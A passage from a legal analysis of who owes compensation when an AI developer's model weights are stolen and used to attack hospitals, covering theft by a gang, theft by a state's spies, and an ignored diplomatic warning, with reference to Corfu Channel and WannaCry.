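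| A | Probably owes nothing | Owes B nothing | May owe B compensation |
| B | May have failed to repair its software | Responsible for losing its copy | May have failed to use what it knew |

### A gang steals the weights

In the first variant, a criminal gang steals L's weights and sells them to the attackers. The gang and its customers are clearly to blame, but the victims may never find them or get any money from them, so L is the obvious company to sue.

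L's position depends on how skilled the gang was. If a developer at level 3 should stop such a gang, the theft would suggest, but not prove, that L fell short. If L had skipped controls that its competitors used, or broken its own published framework, a court could reasonably find it negligent. L might still escape liability in a court that followed the Indiana dynamite case.

A probably owes B nothing, because a general duty to make developers secure their weights isn't yet established. A would be wise to help anyway, by finding the gang and letting B's victims sue L in A's courts.

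### B's own agents steal the weights

In the second variant, B's intelligence service copies the weights, and a contractor at the service sells that copy to the attackers. B is in the NSA's position, and its complaint against A is very weak. The 2001 articles reduce reparation when the injured state contributed to its own injury, and B contributed almost everything. If the attackers also attack hospitals in state D, D's best claim is against B.

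A may even have a complaint against B. Governments disagree about whether such an intrusion is unlawful, but if it is, A could demand that B destroy any remaining copies of the weights and promise not to steal more.

L is less exposed than in the first variant. If B's intelligence service mounted the kind of operation that no developer can reliably stop, L wasn't careless in failing to stop it. But if the spies used a weakness that a moderately skilled criminal could have found, L was careless, and an injured company in B that had no part in its government's theft could say so. L would answer that it could hardly have foreseen a government stealing a model and then losing it, though EternalBlue makes that answer less convincing.

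But B's spying doesn't always excuse everyone else. If B's agents took one copy and a gang separately took another, and the attackers used the gang's copy, B's theft didn't contribute to the harm. B would have to show which copy the attackers used, which would be difficult because the two files would be identical.

### A ignores a specific warning

In the third variant, B sends A a diplomatic note that names L and the gang and says the theft will happen within a month. An official in A files the note and tells nobody. Three weeks later the gang takes the weights, and the attack on B follows.

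The thief and the attackers are as guilty as before, but A's position is much worse, because it knew of a particular danger and had time to act. *Corfu Channel*, in which Albania failed to warn British ships about mines, is B's best precedent. Britain recovered its full claim of £843,947, although the International Court of Justice never found that Albania had laid the mines. A state that fails to act can therefore owe the whole loss even if somebody else did the deliberate part. (Albania didn't agree to a settlement until 1992.)

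A could still reply that the attack on B's hospitals, unlike the mines, isn't on A's territory. It could also dispute causation. In 2007 the same Court held that Serbia had failed to try to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica, and the remedy for that failure was a judgment declaring the breach. The Court ordered no compensation for it because it couldn't conclude that Serbia's efforts would have averted the killing.

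B would therefore need to show that L would have stopped the theft if A had passed on the note. It would help B's case that Anthropic contained the unauthorised access in April 2026 within 90 minutes of receiving a tip. L could have moved the weights or disconnected the system that held them. If the warning had a 60% chance of preventing the theft, a tribunal could award B all $10 billion, nothing, or $6 billion for the lost chance. International law doesn't clearly settle which of these is correct.

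L's liability depends on whether A passed on the warning. If A didn't, L is in the same position as in the first variant. If A telephoned L and L's managers did nothing, they knowingly took the risk, and an American court might add punitive damages.

B also has to explain what it did during those weeks. It knew that criminals might soon have a model that could find software flaws, so it had reason to prepare its hospitals. A tribunal could refuse compensation for damage that B could reasonably have avoided. Many of WannaCry's victims, for example, could have avoided damage by installing a free patch released two months before the attack.
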